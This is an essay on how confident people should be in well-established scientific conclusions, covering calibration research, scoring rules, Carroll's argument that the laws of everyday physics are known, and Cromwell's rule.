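# How Confident to Be in Well-Established Science, and When Too Little Confidence Misleads

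## What calibration and underconfidence mean

A person's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often they are right. Psychologists have measured calibration for decades, mostly with quiz questions and weather forecasts, and the idea applies just as well to science. A laboratory result from last month deserves less confidence than the conclusion that DNA carries hereditary information. But scientists learn early in their training never to call anything certain, and this habit can lead them to express the same mild doubt about both.

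People disagree about whether the habit does harm. Critics say that routinely adding "we could be wrong" misinforms people about theories that have passed many tests, because it makes settled matters sound open. Defenders reply that scientists' confidence has often been misplaced, and that many confidently reported findings have failed to replicate. Both could be right, because the critics are mostly thinking of old, heavily tested theories and the defenders of new results.

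### Credence, odds and calibration

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review for the US Department of Defense, treat this probability as a degree of belief, which is a fact about the person and not about the world. Someone who gives 0.7 to a claim that turns out false may therefore have judged it well. But if she gives 0.7 to 10,000 unrelated claims and only 25 of them are true, her probabilities are far too high.

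A credence can also be written as odds, the chance of being right against the chance of being wrong. A credence of 0.9, for example, is odds of 9:1. Odds make differences near certainty easier to see. Credences of 99% and 99.9% differ by less than one percentage point, but their odds are 99:1 and 999:1. Someone with the higher credence expects one mistake in a thousand claims instead of ten.

Calibration is the match between a person's stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. If she is calibrated, 80% of the claims she gives an 80% probability are true in the long run, and the same holds for every other probability. She is overconfident if only 70% of her 80% claims are true, and underconfident if 95% are.

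Those definitions count successes and failures. For a single scientific theory there is nothing to count, and the useful definitions refer to evidence instead: overconfidence is giving a claim more probability than the evidence supports, and underconfidence is giving it less. LessWrong's *Underconfidence*, a wiki entry on a forum about reasoning, has much the same definition, that of being more uncertain than one's prior beliefs and evidence justify. (Psychologists also call people overconfident when they overrate their own performance or their rank among others. Moore and Healy separate both of these from "overprecision", too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, which is the kind at issue with scientific claims.)

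A bad calibration record is a sign of unjustified confidence, but it isn't proof. In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (2020), the philosopher Kevin Dorst describes an urn that holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone will draw one coin and toss it 100 times. The reasonable credence in heads is 60% for every toss, but the tosses will land either all heads or all tails. A sensible person is sure to look badly calibrated, because the same coin determines whether all 100 claims are true. Scientific claims that share an assumption can fail together in the same way.

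Two more distinctions matter for the dispute. The first is between held confidence, which is how probable a person believes a claim is, and stated confidence, which is how probable she tells others it is. A biologist may hold a credence of 0.999 and still write "the evidence suggests" out of habit or politeness, which leaves her readers underconfident even though she is not. The second is between established conclusions and frontier claims. An established conclusion has a stated scope and has survived many independent tests, and the relevant scientists treat it as fact. A frontier claim is still being tested and rests on few or recent results.

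### What each error costs

A scoring rule puts a price on miscalibration. It is a formula that turns a stated probability, together with the eventual truth, into a penalty. Under the logarithmic score the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the person gave to whatever turned out true:

penalty = −ln(p)

Suppose a scientist gives a claim a 90% probability. If the claim is true, her penalty is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. If it is false, she gave the truth only 10%, so her penalty is −ln(0.1), or about 2.30. If she had said 99.9%, the penalty would be about 0.001 if the claim were true and 6.91 if it were false. If she had said 100% and been wrong, the penalty would be infinite. That is a good reason not to claim certainty, but it is no reason to stop at 90% when the evidence supports 99.9%.

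The score also rewards honesty. If a share q of some set of claims is true and a person gives each of them probability p, her average penalty is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. Scores with this property are called "proper". The best known of the others is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. But it works poorly near certainty, where its penalties for false claims hardly differ. The Brier penalty for a false claim is 0.980 at a stated probability of 99% and 0.9998 at 99.99%, while the logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2.

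Suppose two scientists rate the same 1,000 claims, one giving 90% confidence every time and the other 99.9%. Their total penalties depend on the kind of claims they rate.

| | Says 90% | Says 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 999 of the 1,000 are true | 107.6 | 7.9 |
| 900 of the 1,000 are true | 325.1 | 691.7 |

In the top row the cautious scientist is underconfident, and her caution costs her about 0.10 per claim more than the calibrated figure would. In the bottom row the bold scientist is overconfident, and that costs about 0.37 per claim. So both errors cost something, and in this pair overconfidence costs more. (As a multiple of what she needed to pay, the cautious scientist does far worse: nearly fourteen times, against about twice for the bold one. But the penalties themselves are what add up.)

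This asymmetry is a fair argument for caution when nobody knows which row a claim belongs to, but the argument stops holding fairly soon as the more reliable row becomes more likely. Suppose a scientist may say only 90% or 99.9%, and is unsure whether a claim comes from the more reliable set or the less reliable one. The higher figure has the lower expected penalty if she thinks the chance that the claim comes from the more reliable set is above about 79%. If she can name any figure, she should choose one in between. Either way, her main task is to judge which set each claim belongs to, and she skips that task if she doubts every claim equally.

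### The hard-easy effect

Most of the evidence on whether people make both errors comes from a simple design. An experimenter asks people questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. For each question, they pick an answer and state the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it is right. The experimenter then compares their average confidence with the share of correct answers.

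Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known series of these experiments in 1977. In one, according to Plous in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but were 68% confident on average. In another, they predicted whether stocks would rise or fall, with 47% accuracy and 65% confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy closed as questions got easier, and people often became underconfident once accuracy passed about 80%. This pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect.

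Lichtenstein and colleagues report that confidence rose less than accuracy as questions got easier. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. To check that mixing hard and easy questions in one long test had not caused the pattern, the researchers gave 48 people a test of 50 hard questions and another 45 people a test of 50 easy ones, and got essentially the same curves.

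Psychology graduate students were no better calibrated on psychology than on general knowledge when they answered 50 questions on each and got 76% right on both. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, a more recent study by Yuhan Han and David Dunning, is closer to the question of confidence in science because its experts included climate scientists. The experts were less overconfident overall than nonexperts, but the John Templeton Foundation's summary of the work attributes this to their having more right answers to be confident about. On the questions they got wrong, they were at least as confident as the nonexperts.

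The hard-easy effect can appear even among perfectly calibrated people, which is a serious objection to treating it as a quirk of the mind. Suppose such people sit a series of tests on which every question has a 75% chance of a right answer. Their confidence stays at 75%, but luck will push some scores up to 80% and others down to 70%. Anyone who then labels the low-scoring tests "hard" and the high-scoring ones "easy" will find five points of overconfidence on the hard tests and five points of underconfidence on the easy ones.

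Random error in people's judgments has a similar effect. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and got both errors from the same data. They found overconfidence when they grouped judgments by stated confidence and checked how often people were right, and underconfidence when they grouped them by objective probability and checked what people had said. A model that adds random error to sound judgments reproduces both results. Some answers are given 99% only because error raised the figure, so answers given 99% are right less often than that. Likewise, some answers that deserve 99% are given less because error lowered the figure.

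Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, collected 130 sets of results. In the 35 sets where researchers had drawn questions at random from a natural group, such as all the countries of the world, average confidence was 73% and accuracy was 72%. In the other 95, confidence was also 73% but accuracy was only 64%, which suggests that experimenters had been picking trick questions. Juslin and his colleagues then corrected 17 of the random sets, all from their own laboratory, for two statistical artefacts. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by about 6 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. Afterwards it fell by 2, which they could not distinguish from zero. They warn that applying several corrections can also compound errors.

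Merkle goes further in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proving that almost any judge will show the effect, including one whose confidence is exactly right on every question. The effect appears whenever the variance of the random error in stated confidence is below the average of t(1 − t), where t is the true chance of a right answer. If those chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the limit is 0.167. Published estimates of the error variance are well below this limit, between 0.015 and 0.03.

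Harvey (1997) replies that some overconfidence remains even with representative questions, and that those who blame noise are using the word "overconfidence" for something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. The hard-easy effect seems to be weak evidence for any built-in tendency to doubt what is well known. But for a listener, the cause of a wrong figure matters less than the fact that it is wrong. Noisy reports of near-certainties will also understate them on average, because a person whose proper credence is 99.9% has far more room to err downwards than upwards.

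The same asymmetry of method helps explain why both sides of the dispute about science can point to evidence. People look overconfident when we start from what they were sure of, but too timid when we start from what is in fact almost always true. As an example of the first approach, Plous reports an experiment in which people who gave odds of between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1 were right only 85% to 90% of the time.

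Calibration also varies a lot with subject matter. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite a classroom exam on which students assigned 100% probability to a single answer in 77% of cases, and were right in 98.7% of those cases. They also cite a study of stock market forecasts in which people were completely certain of only 40 of their 7,896 predictions, and 12 of those 40 came true. Nobody has run a comparable test of scientists on established conclusions, and trivia questions that people answer with 80% or 90% accuracy are very different from a theory that deserves 99.9% confidence.

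### Overcorrection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning and AI, has argued that people who lower their confidence to avoid the better-known error of overconfidence risk becoming underconfident, especially if they take the research on bias seriously. They know that they are biased but not by how much, so they keep correcting a little more, with no way to know when they have gone too far. They may also prefer to err towards underconfidence because it looks modest rather than proud. Yudkowsky is mostly concerned with people's doubts about their own abilities, which keep them from trying things. He calls underconfidence a mistake that stops people from getting the experience that would correct it.

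Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested the idea directly, though on a small sample, in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* They put 500 two-choice questions about populations, distances and dates to eight people, including themselves, who knew the research on overconfidence, and to twelve people with no training. Eleven of the twelve untrained people were overconfident. On average they were 74% sure and 68% right. All eight experts were underconfident, and on average they were 68% sure and 75% right. Even on the harder half of the questions, six of the eight were slightly underconfident.

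The experts adjusted better to the difficulty of the questions, and when they claimed complete certainty they were right 97% of the time, against 85% for the untrained group. But their overall miscalibration, which the researchers measured as the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.0100, against 0.0118 for the untrained group, a difference that chance could easily explain. This suggests that the experts had replaced one error with another of about the same size, though no one had tested these eight before they learned about overconfidence. The inference is plausible because 19 staff at the institute where the two researchers had worked, who knew nothing of the research, had earlier shown the usual severe overconfidence.

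Another fifteen people had earlier taken long practice tests with feedback on their calibration, and their miscalibration was about half that of either other group. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff add that the difficulty of the test may just have happened to suit them. The result fits Yudkowsky's advice to test one's calibration rather than argue oneself into more or less confidence. It also fits the good calibration of weather forecasters, who learn within a day or so whether it rained.

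Established conclusions offer no such feedback. If a scientist gives 99.9% confidence to each of 100 independent claims and that figure is right, she has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is only 99%, she still has about a 37% chance of seeing none. Her record on 100 claims can therefore hardly show which figure is right, even though the error rate is ten times higher at 99%.

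## Which claims count as established, and within what limits

Without a useful track record, a scientist has to judge an established conclusion by the evidence for it, and she first needs to know exactly what the claim is. "DNA carries hereditary information" is false as it stands, because influenza viruses carry their genes in RNA. Restricted to cells, the claim is about as secure as anything in biology. That restriction is part of the claim's scope, meaning the conditions under which it is supposed to hold and how precisely. Very high confidence nearly always belongs to claims with a stated scope, which people often leave out when they argue about whether science can be sure of anything.

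### Newton's law of gravity

Newton's law gives the force of attraction between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. As a universal law this is false. It fails where gravity is strong, and physicists use Einstein's general relativity there instead. A small failure shows up even in the solar system: the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's law can explain. But the law is perfectly good for flying a rocket to the Moon, as the physicist Sean Carroll remarks in a post for Discover about the "range of validity" of theories.

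Physicists can say roughly where that range ends. For strong gravity, the relevant quantity is GM/rc², where M is the mass of the attracting body and c is the speed of light. This quantity is around 0.2 at the surface of a neutron star and less than one part in a billion at the surface of the Earth.

To test gravity at short distances, physicists look for an extra force whose strength relative to gravity is α and which fades out beyond some range. If Newton was right, α is zero. Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki (2026), in *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law*, report that experiments have limited α to less than 10⁻⁴ for ranges of a few centimetres, but tests at much smaller distances are far less precise. According to *Optomechanical vector sensing of new forces at 6 micron separation* (2024), nobody has directly measured gravity between objects whose faces are less than 52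 micrometres apart, about the width of a hair.

A person could reasonably hold different credences in three claims about Newton's law of gravitation. The claim that it holds exactly and everywhere deserves a credence near 0, while the claim that it holds to about one part in ten thousand between laboratory masses a few centimetres apart deserves one near 1. The claim that it holds at a separation of one micrometre is still at the frontier of research.

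### Asimov on degrees of error

A student of English literature wrote to Asimov that people in every century had thought they understood the universe and had always been wrong, so modern knowledge must be wrong too. In *The Relativity of Wrong*, Asimov (1989) replied that some errors are much bigger than others, and used the shape of the Earth as his example.

| Supposed shape | Curvature, in inches per mile | Size of the next correction |
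|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 8 |
| Sphere | 8 everywhere | about 0.03 |
| Oblate spheroid | 7.973 to 8.027, depending on place | millionths of an inch |

The Greeks had good evidence against a flat Earth by about 350 BC, including the round shadow that the Earth casts on the Moon in an eclipse. Newton later worked out that a spinning planet should bulge at the equator. The Earth does, but its longest diameter, 12,755 km, is only a third of one percent greater than its shortest, 12,711 km. In 1958 measurements from the satellite Vanguard I showed that the southern half of the bulge is slightly fatter than the northern half, by a matter of yards. People who thought the Earth was a sphere were therefore wrong, but about 300 times less wrong than people who thought it was flat.

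I think Asimov's essay answers the student, because we learn very little from "every past theory was wrong" without knowing how wrong each one was. But Asimov measures error only in numbers. He points out that a flat Earth must either go on forever or have an edge, while a sphere does neither, so a correction of eight inches per mile came with a completely new picture of the world. The Earth-centred model of the planets also gave fairly good predictions, but few people would call it approximately true. A theory's accurate predictions are therefore better evidence that it will predict similar things accurately than that its picture of the world is right.

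Asimov's argument also relies on hindsight. He can say how wrong the flat Earth theory was because he knows the right answer. The Sumerians had no way of knowing that their idea was accurate enough for a field but not for an ocean. To be very confident in a current theory, we need some idea of its limits before anyone has found its successor.

### Carroll's argument

In a 2010 blog post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, Carroll argued that physicists already have all the basic laws they need to account for what people see around them. *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021) makes the claim precise. The laws are those of the "Core Theory", Frank Wilczek's name for the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity, which Carroll's argument includes only where gravity is fairly weak.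 "Everyday life" covers whatever people normally experience, including sunlight, but not black holes, the early universe or dark matter.

The argument has five premises:

1. The laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
2. The Core Theory is a theory of this kind, and it agrees with all the experimental data in the everyday range.
3. Such a theory could be wrong or incomplete in only two ways: the known fields might behave differently from what physicists think, or there might be additional fields.
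4. The known fields could behave differently enough to affect everyday life only by grossly violating what physicists expect of such theories, and experiments limit this possibility as well.
5. Experiments also show that any additional fields must be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to affect everyday life.

He concludes that we have good reason to think that physicists know these laws completely.

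The argument depends mostly on the idea of an effective field theory. A quantum field theory describes the world as a set of fields that fill space, and treats particles as the smallest possible ripples in them. Physicists trust an effective theory only below a certain energy, called the cutoff. An engineer can calculate how water flows through a pipe without knowing anything about molecules, because the water's density and viscosity capture all the molecular behavior that matters to the flow. Similarly, whatever happens above the cutoff affects events far below it only through a few measurable quantities, such as masses and charges, and through corrections that shrink as the energy falls.

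This lets physicists make real predictions without knowing what happens at high energies. *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) applies the same point even to quantum gravity. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* notes that the deeper theory need not be a field theory.

Carroll puts the cutoff for the Core Theory at 10¹¹ electron volts (eV) or higher. (One electron volt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery.) The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together at about 10¹³ eV, but each proton's energy is spread over many smaller constituents, so the individual collisions that physicists have explored thoroughly have energies of about 10¹¹ eV.

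Everyday energies per particle are far below the cutoff. A proton in a speeding bullet has about 0.01 eV of energy from the bullet's motion, and breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV. Fusing deuterium with tritium releases about 1.8 × 10⁷ eV. To leave a margin, Carroll sets the upper limit for everyday energies at 10⁹ eV, still a hundredth of the cutoff.

The gap matters because a typical correction from unknown high-energy physics has a size of about

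c × (E/Λ)²

where E is the energy of the process, Λ is the cutoff and c is a number that physicists expect to be somewhere around 1. At the very edge of everyday life this gives one part in ten thousand. For chemistry, at 10 eV, it gives one part in 10²⁰.

No theorem guarantees that c is around 1. Carroll's evidence is that c is close to 1 in cases where physicists know the full theory and can calculate it. Similar reasoning fails badly for the energy of empty space, which is enormously smaller than it suggests. But c would have to be about 10¹⁸ before the correction reached even 1% in chemistry, so physicists could be very wrong about c without damaging the argument.

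Newton's law did not indicate where it would fail. As Carroll says, it might have broken down for strong gravity or for very weak gravity, at high speeds, or for antimatter. The only way to find out was to test each case. An effective field theory does indicate where to expect failure, at high energy per particle, so physicists can trust it in some everyday situations that they have never tested directly. This holds only if the basic principles of quantum field theory are right.

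### Unknown particles and forces

Even if the known fields all behave as expected, an unknown particle could also be affecting matter, perhaps in the brain. Carroll's answer relies on a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. Suppose an unknown particle X can bounce off an electron. Crossing symmetry relates the strength of that process to the strength of another, in which an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilate and produce an X and an anti-X. So if X affects electrons strongly enough to matter, physicists can make it by colliding electrons with positrons.

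Physicists could detect an unknown particle even if it left no track. The Z boson, a heavy particle made in large numbers at the LEP collider in Geneva, decays in several ways. Each additional way shortens its life, and a shorter life means a wider spread in its measured energy. Physicists express the result as the number of light neutrino species, although any other invisible particle it decayed into would raise the count too. The Core Theory has three species. Carroll cites a measurement of 2.9840 ± 0.0082, and infers that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos themselves interact so weakly that, of the enormous number passing through a person's body in a lifetime, about one hits an atom.

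That measurement was already out of date. It sat about two standard errors below 3, which had puzzled physicists for twenty years. Janot and Jadach (2019), in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*, recalculated how often electrons and positrons scatter at small angles, a rate physicists had used to work out how many collisions took place. With this and an earlier correction, the count became 2.9963 ± 0.0074, and the discrepancy disappeared. The third significant figure changed, but the case against a fourth full species did not depend on it, because a fourth would have been more than 100 standard errors away both before and after the correction.

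Particles too heavy for any collider to produce could still exist, but their total mass can't exceed that of dark matter, which limits how common they are. If each had a mass equivalent to 3 × 10¹¹ eV, there could be at most about one per litre of space near the Earth. By comparison, a litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules.

The remaining possibility is a field whose particles interact too feebly for colliders to find, but which builds up into a force between large objects. Gravity is an example, and physicists call any further one a "fifth force". Experimenters look for it by measuring the forces between objects, including objects with different chemical compositions in case the force acts only on some particles. Carroll reports the following limits:

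| Range of the force | Strongest force still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre or more | less than a thousandth of gravity |
| 0.1 millimetres | about as strong as gravity |
| 1 micrometre | 10⁹ times gravity, or 10⁻²⁷ of electromagnetism |
| Size of an atom | less than 10⁻⁶ of electromagnetism |

Physicists could have missed a force a billion times stronger than gravity because gravity between small objects is so weak that stray electrical forces would swamp even this. At such distances Carroll's claim is much safer than Newton's law, because it doesn't require physicists to know how gravity behaves between two bacteria, only that it makes no difference to the bacteria.

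### What Carroll does not claim

Readers of the 2010 post objected that nobody understands turbulence or consciousness. In a follow-up on Preposterous Universe, *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life*, Carroll compared this objection to telling someone who knows the rules of chess that he isn't a grandmaster. Carroll claims only that physicists know the rules. He doesn't think particle physics helps much with psychology or economics, or that physicists are close to a theory of everything. Dark matter alone shows that the Core Theory is incomplete as an account of the universe.

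Carroll doesn't claim proof in *We Know All The Particles And Forces That We're Made Of*. He says "we could always be wrong", and one way he lists is that the Sun might not rise tomorrow. He adds that quantum field theory could fail in the everyday world, but that "the smart money is against it".

He makes his most ambitious claim in *One Last Stab* (Preposterous Universe, 2010), where he predicts that in a thousand years scientists will still explain a solid table in terms of electrons, protons and neutrons. The 2021 paper does not need so strong a claim. As one of his critics pointed out, relativity kept most of Newton's predictions but changed what physicists mean by mass, space and time. The concept of an electron could change in a similar way. The evidence that the Core Theory is accurate at everyday energies is stronger than the evidence that physicists will always describe the world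 in its terms.

### Did physicists say the same before 1900?

The obvious objection is that physicists have thought they were finished before. The usual evidence is a remark that Lord Kelvin supposedly made in 1900: "There is nothing new to be discovered in physics now." Passon (2021), in *Kelvin's clouds*, could not find it in Kelvin's lecture of that year or in any of his other writings. The lecture was about two "clouds" over the theory of heat and light. Kelvin called one of them, the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, "very dense", and he never called the clouds "small", as textbooks often do.

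*Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (Montambaux, 2026) explains the second of the two problems Kelvin pointed out. The physics of the time predicted a heat capacity of 7R/2 per mole for a gas of two-atom molecules, where R is the gas constant, but experiments gave about 5R/2. The solutions to the two problems turned out to involve relativity and quantum mechanics, so Kelvin is a poor example of complacency.

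Albert Michelson is a better example of an overconfident physicist. In 1894 he said it seemed probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have been firmly established", though he first warned that physics might still have marvels in store. By 1903 he was writing that the more important fundamental laws "have all been discovered", and that the chance of new discoveries ever supplanting them was "exceedingly remote". Montambaux defends him because he expected precise measurement to reveal new facts and laws. Michelson did expect that, but he also expected the old laws to survive these discoveries, and in 1905 Einstein published special relativity. Max Planck recalled in 1924 that his teacher Philipp von Jolly had told him fifty years earlier that physics was nearly complete. The legend is exaggerated, but some physicists were overconfident in this way.

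Carroll replies that their theories, like Newton's law, did not specify where they would fail. He adds that anyone in 1900 could have refuted the claim by pointing to ordinary things that physics could not explain, such as why the Sun shines or why tables are solid. *Future Summary* makes much the same point about classical physics, which could not address what matter is or why it is that way.

Kelvin's second cloud may be the best example. Air consists almost entirely of two-atom molecules, so the conflict between theory and experiment involved ordinary air. Kelvin devoted 45 paragraphs to it, which counts against the sceptical reply that people of the time didn't regard such puzzles as serious and that we may likewise be overlooking ours.

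Michelson's claim covered the fundamental laws of physical science in general. Paul Dirac, whom a commenter on Carroll's blog quoted, made a narrower claim. He wrote in 1929 that physicists completely knew the laws needed for "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry". Physicists have since discovered the neutron, quarks and the Higgs boson, but chemists have not needed a new fundamental law. Two cases can't settle how often such claims hold up, but they suggest that we should count claims with stated limits separately from those without.

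### Whether "everyday" means anything

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected in Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019) that leading thinkers in almost any age could have said the same. The ancient Greeks probably believed they understood the physics of their everyday lives. Fortnow's own everyday life includes a GPS receiver, which relies on relativity, and he would use a teleporter every day too if someone invented one.

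Carroll's boundary for "everyday" is an energy per particle, which doesn't move when people buy new devices. Part of this objection would be a good one if he had defined "everyday" by what people happen to do. GPS satellites and computer chips fall well inside the boundary, and the Core Theory already covers both. A teleporter that worked by unknown physics would count against him, but he doesn't expect one. He says the most recently discovered particle or force to find a technological use is arguably the pion, discovered in 1947.

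Another worry is that anyone can claim complete knowledge by excluding whatever is unknown. A reader of Fortnow's blog joked that the laws of computing are completely known if we leave out P versus NP, the field's most famous problem, "and the like". A reader of Preposterous Universe likewise complained that Carroll had qualified his claim until it was meaningless.

I don't think he has. His claim rules out much that many people believe, including astrology, since no force, known or undiscovered, could let the planets influence a newborn child. It also makes a risky prediction, because a single everyday phenomenon that conflicted with the Core Theory would refute it. A limited claim is fair if someone could set its limits without first checking where it fails, and an energy scale passes that test.

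### Quantum field theory and physicalism

Of Carroll's premises, the claim that the laws of everyday life take the form of an effective quantum field theory has the least direct support. Carroll relies on Steven Weinberg's argument that any theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and relativity, describes particles, and is local, meaning roughly that widely separated events don't affect each other. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. Experimenters have tested its assumptions very precisely, but almost entirely on inanimate matter.

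Carroll concedes that if locality failed, a force could depend on how particles are arranged. The same electrons, protons and neutrons might then produce the force when they form a human brain but not when they form a cantaloupe. He knows of no careful study of this possibility and sees little reason for one. The physicist Don Page takes it a bit more seriously. In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), he writes that reading Carroll's book made him realise that "we have virtually no direct evidence" on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. He sketches a way signals might cross part of a brain faster than light, arriving between 10 attoseconds (10⁻¹⁷ seconds) and 300 picoseconds (3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds) early.

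Page thinks it improbable that consciousness has this effect, and simpler to suppose that it doesn't. But he is right that collider experiments support a conclusion about brains only if atoms follow the same rules in both places. There is good reason to think they do, since atoms have followed the same rules in every other arrangement physicists have checked, and a brain's complexity is no evidence of new physics. This is still an inference, and it deserves somewhat less confidence than the same claim about a table.

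Carroll also assumes physicalism, the view that everything in the world is physical and obeys physical laws. If that is wrong, he says, "all bets are off". The assumption matters most for his boldest conclusion, that there is no life after death. Someone who believes that a soul moves the body already rejects physicalism, so the argument can't refute her belief.

Carroll's argument can show someone who believes in souls that if a soul acts on the brain, the equation that describes electrons at ordinary energies must be wrong there, and that she needs to explain how. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) calls this a good question, but dismisses the older objection, that souls would violate the conservation of energy, as begging the question. Still, nobody can use Carroll's argument to become more confident that there is no afterlife than they already are in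 physicalism, which no collider has tested.

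## How much probability doubt of an established conclusion deserves

Stating a claim's scope removes the easiest reasons to doubt it, but some doubt always remains. This residual doubt is the probability that the claim is false even within its stated limits. A simple argument says that for an established conclusion it is very small, and that any particular rival's share of it is smaller still:

1. No claim about the world has a probability of exactly 1.
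2. Independent tests multiply the odds on a claim, so a claim that keeps passing them soon reaches very high odds.
3. Many alternatives share whatever probability is left, and most of them are small corrections to the claim.
4. So any particular rival gets only a sliver.

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that an established conclusion is false, and one rival deserves a tenth of that probability. The rival then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. Even if the established conclusion turned out to be false, the odds would be nine to one against that rival.

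### Cromwell's rule

Statisticians call the first premise Cromwell's rule. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who appealed to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* reserves a probability of 1 for statements that logic can show to be true, and 0 for those it can show to be false. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) presents the rule as a formal statement of scientific fallibilism, the view that any scientific belief might be wrong.

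The reason for the rule is the way people should learn from evidence. In a talk on teaching statistics, Lindley (1990) gave Bayes' theorem in its simplest form:

final odds = original odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence changes the odds of a claim by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the original odds are zero, they stay zero whatever the evidence. Elsewhere, Lindley gave the example of the theory that the Moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gives it no chance would be unmoved even by astronauts returning with samples of cheese. He thought one chance in a million was enough to avoid this, so the rule requires very little doubt and permits a credence of 0.999999, though not 1.

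Yudkowsky goes further in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. He would not even give a probability of 1 to a die landing on one of its six faces, since it might land on an edge. He prefers to measure confidence in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Decibels |
|---|---|
| 0.502 | 0.03 |
| 0.503 | 0.05 |
| 0.9999 | 40 |
| 0.99999 | 50 |

The last two probabilities look closer together than the first two, but moving from one to the other takes far more evidence. Certainty corresponds to infinitely many decibels, so reaching it would take infinitely strong evidence.

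Yudkowsky admits that this reform would require mathematicians to derive some standard theorems again, because probability theory relies on the probabilities of all the possibilities adding up to 1. But his scale is useful without the reform. It shows that "not quite certain" covers an enormous range, so two people who both accept Cromwell's rule can have very different levels of confidence.

### How tests multiply the odds

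Suppose a test has a likelihood ratio of 10, meaning that a true claim is ten times more likely to pass it than a false one. If a claim starts at even odds and passes, its odds become 10 to 1. After a second such test they are 100 to 1, and after ten they are 10 billion to 1.

The starting odds matter less than one might expect. A sceptic who began at a million to one against the claim would be at 10,000 to one in its favour after the same ten tests, and at ten billion to one after six more. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, describes this as the usual pattern in science, where researchers disagree at first, sometimes vigorously, and come to agree as they see more data.

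The same arithmetic supports the third premise. Each test the claim passed made rivals that predicted a different result less probable, but it didn't count against rivals that predicted the same result. Most of the rivals that remain plausible therefore agree with the claim about nearly everything scientists have checked. General relativity was such a rival to Newton's law of gravity. Once a claim has a stated scope, many of the corrections such rivals make fall outside it and don't count against the claim.

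How the remaining probability is divided depends on the claim. A broad theory could be wrong in hundreds of ways, which would all share that probability. But if the claim is only that a drug lowers blood pressure, the one alternative is that it doesn't, and that alternative gets all of the remaining probability. The "tenth" in the example above is an illustration, and anyone using the argument has to justify the figure they give a particular rival.

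### From "not certain" to "a real chance"

People can abuse both Cromwell's rule and Yudkowsky's version of it by moving from "scientists aren't certain" to "there is a real chance that they are wrong". In *But There's Still a Chance, Right?*, Yudkowsky recalls telling a man who didn't believe in evolution that humans and chimpanzees share 98% of their DNA. The man suggested that this might be a coincidence. Yudkowsky said the odds against that were something like 2 to the power of 750 million to one, and the man replied, "But there's still a chance, right?"

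Yudkowsky thinks the man sorted arguments into certain and uncertain ones, and felt free to ignore the uncertain ones. But if he could ignore odds like those because he wanted to, he could ignore a proof for the same reason. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Fallacy of Gray*, generalises the mistake to people who notice that nothing is black or white and conclude that everything is the same shade of gray. We can't be certain that the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, or that the Moon isn't made of green cheese, but it doesn't follow that the claim about the Sun is as doubtful as the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese.

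People may still have good reason to act on a small probability. A homeowner may sensibly insure against a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire because the loss would be so large, but buying the insurance doesn't make a fire more likely.

Yudkowsky concedes that he didn't win the exchange cleanly. He can't remember where he got his figure, and he points out that people who calculate such odds must be wrong far more often than the odds allow. (The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is much greater than one in 2 to the power of 750 million.)

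Another weakness of his figure is that it compares common ancestry only with coincidence, which few opponents of evolution believe in. They are more likely to say that a designer used similar DNA for similar animals, which would make the similarity unsurprising. The 98% figure by itself is therefore weak evidence for common ancestry over design. As Lindley says, we have to ask how probable the evidence would be if the theory were false, and the answer depends on what would be true instead.

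Better evidence against separate design comes from features that a designer would have had no obvious reason to create. Humans and chimpanzees both carry a disabled version of the gene that lets most mammals make vitamin C. The similarities between species also form a branching tree, as we would expect if species inherited their features from shared ancestors, whereas a designer could have combined parts from anywhere.

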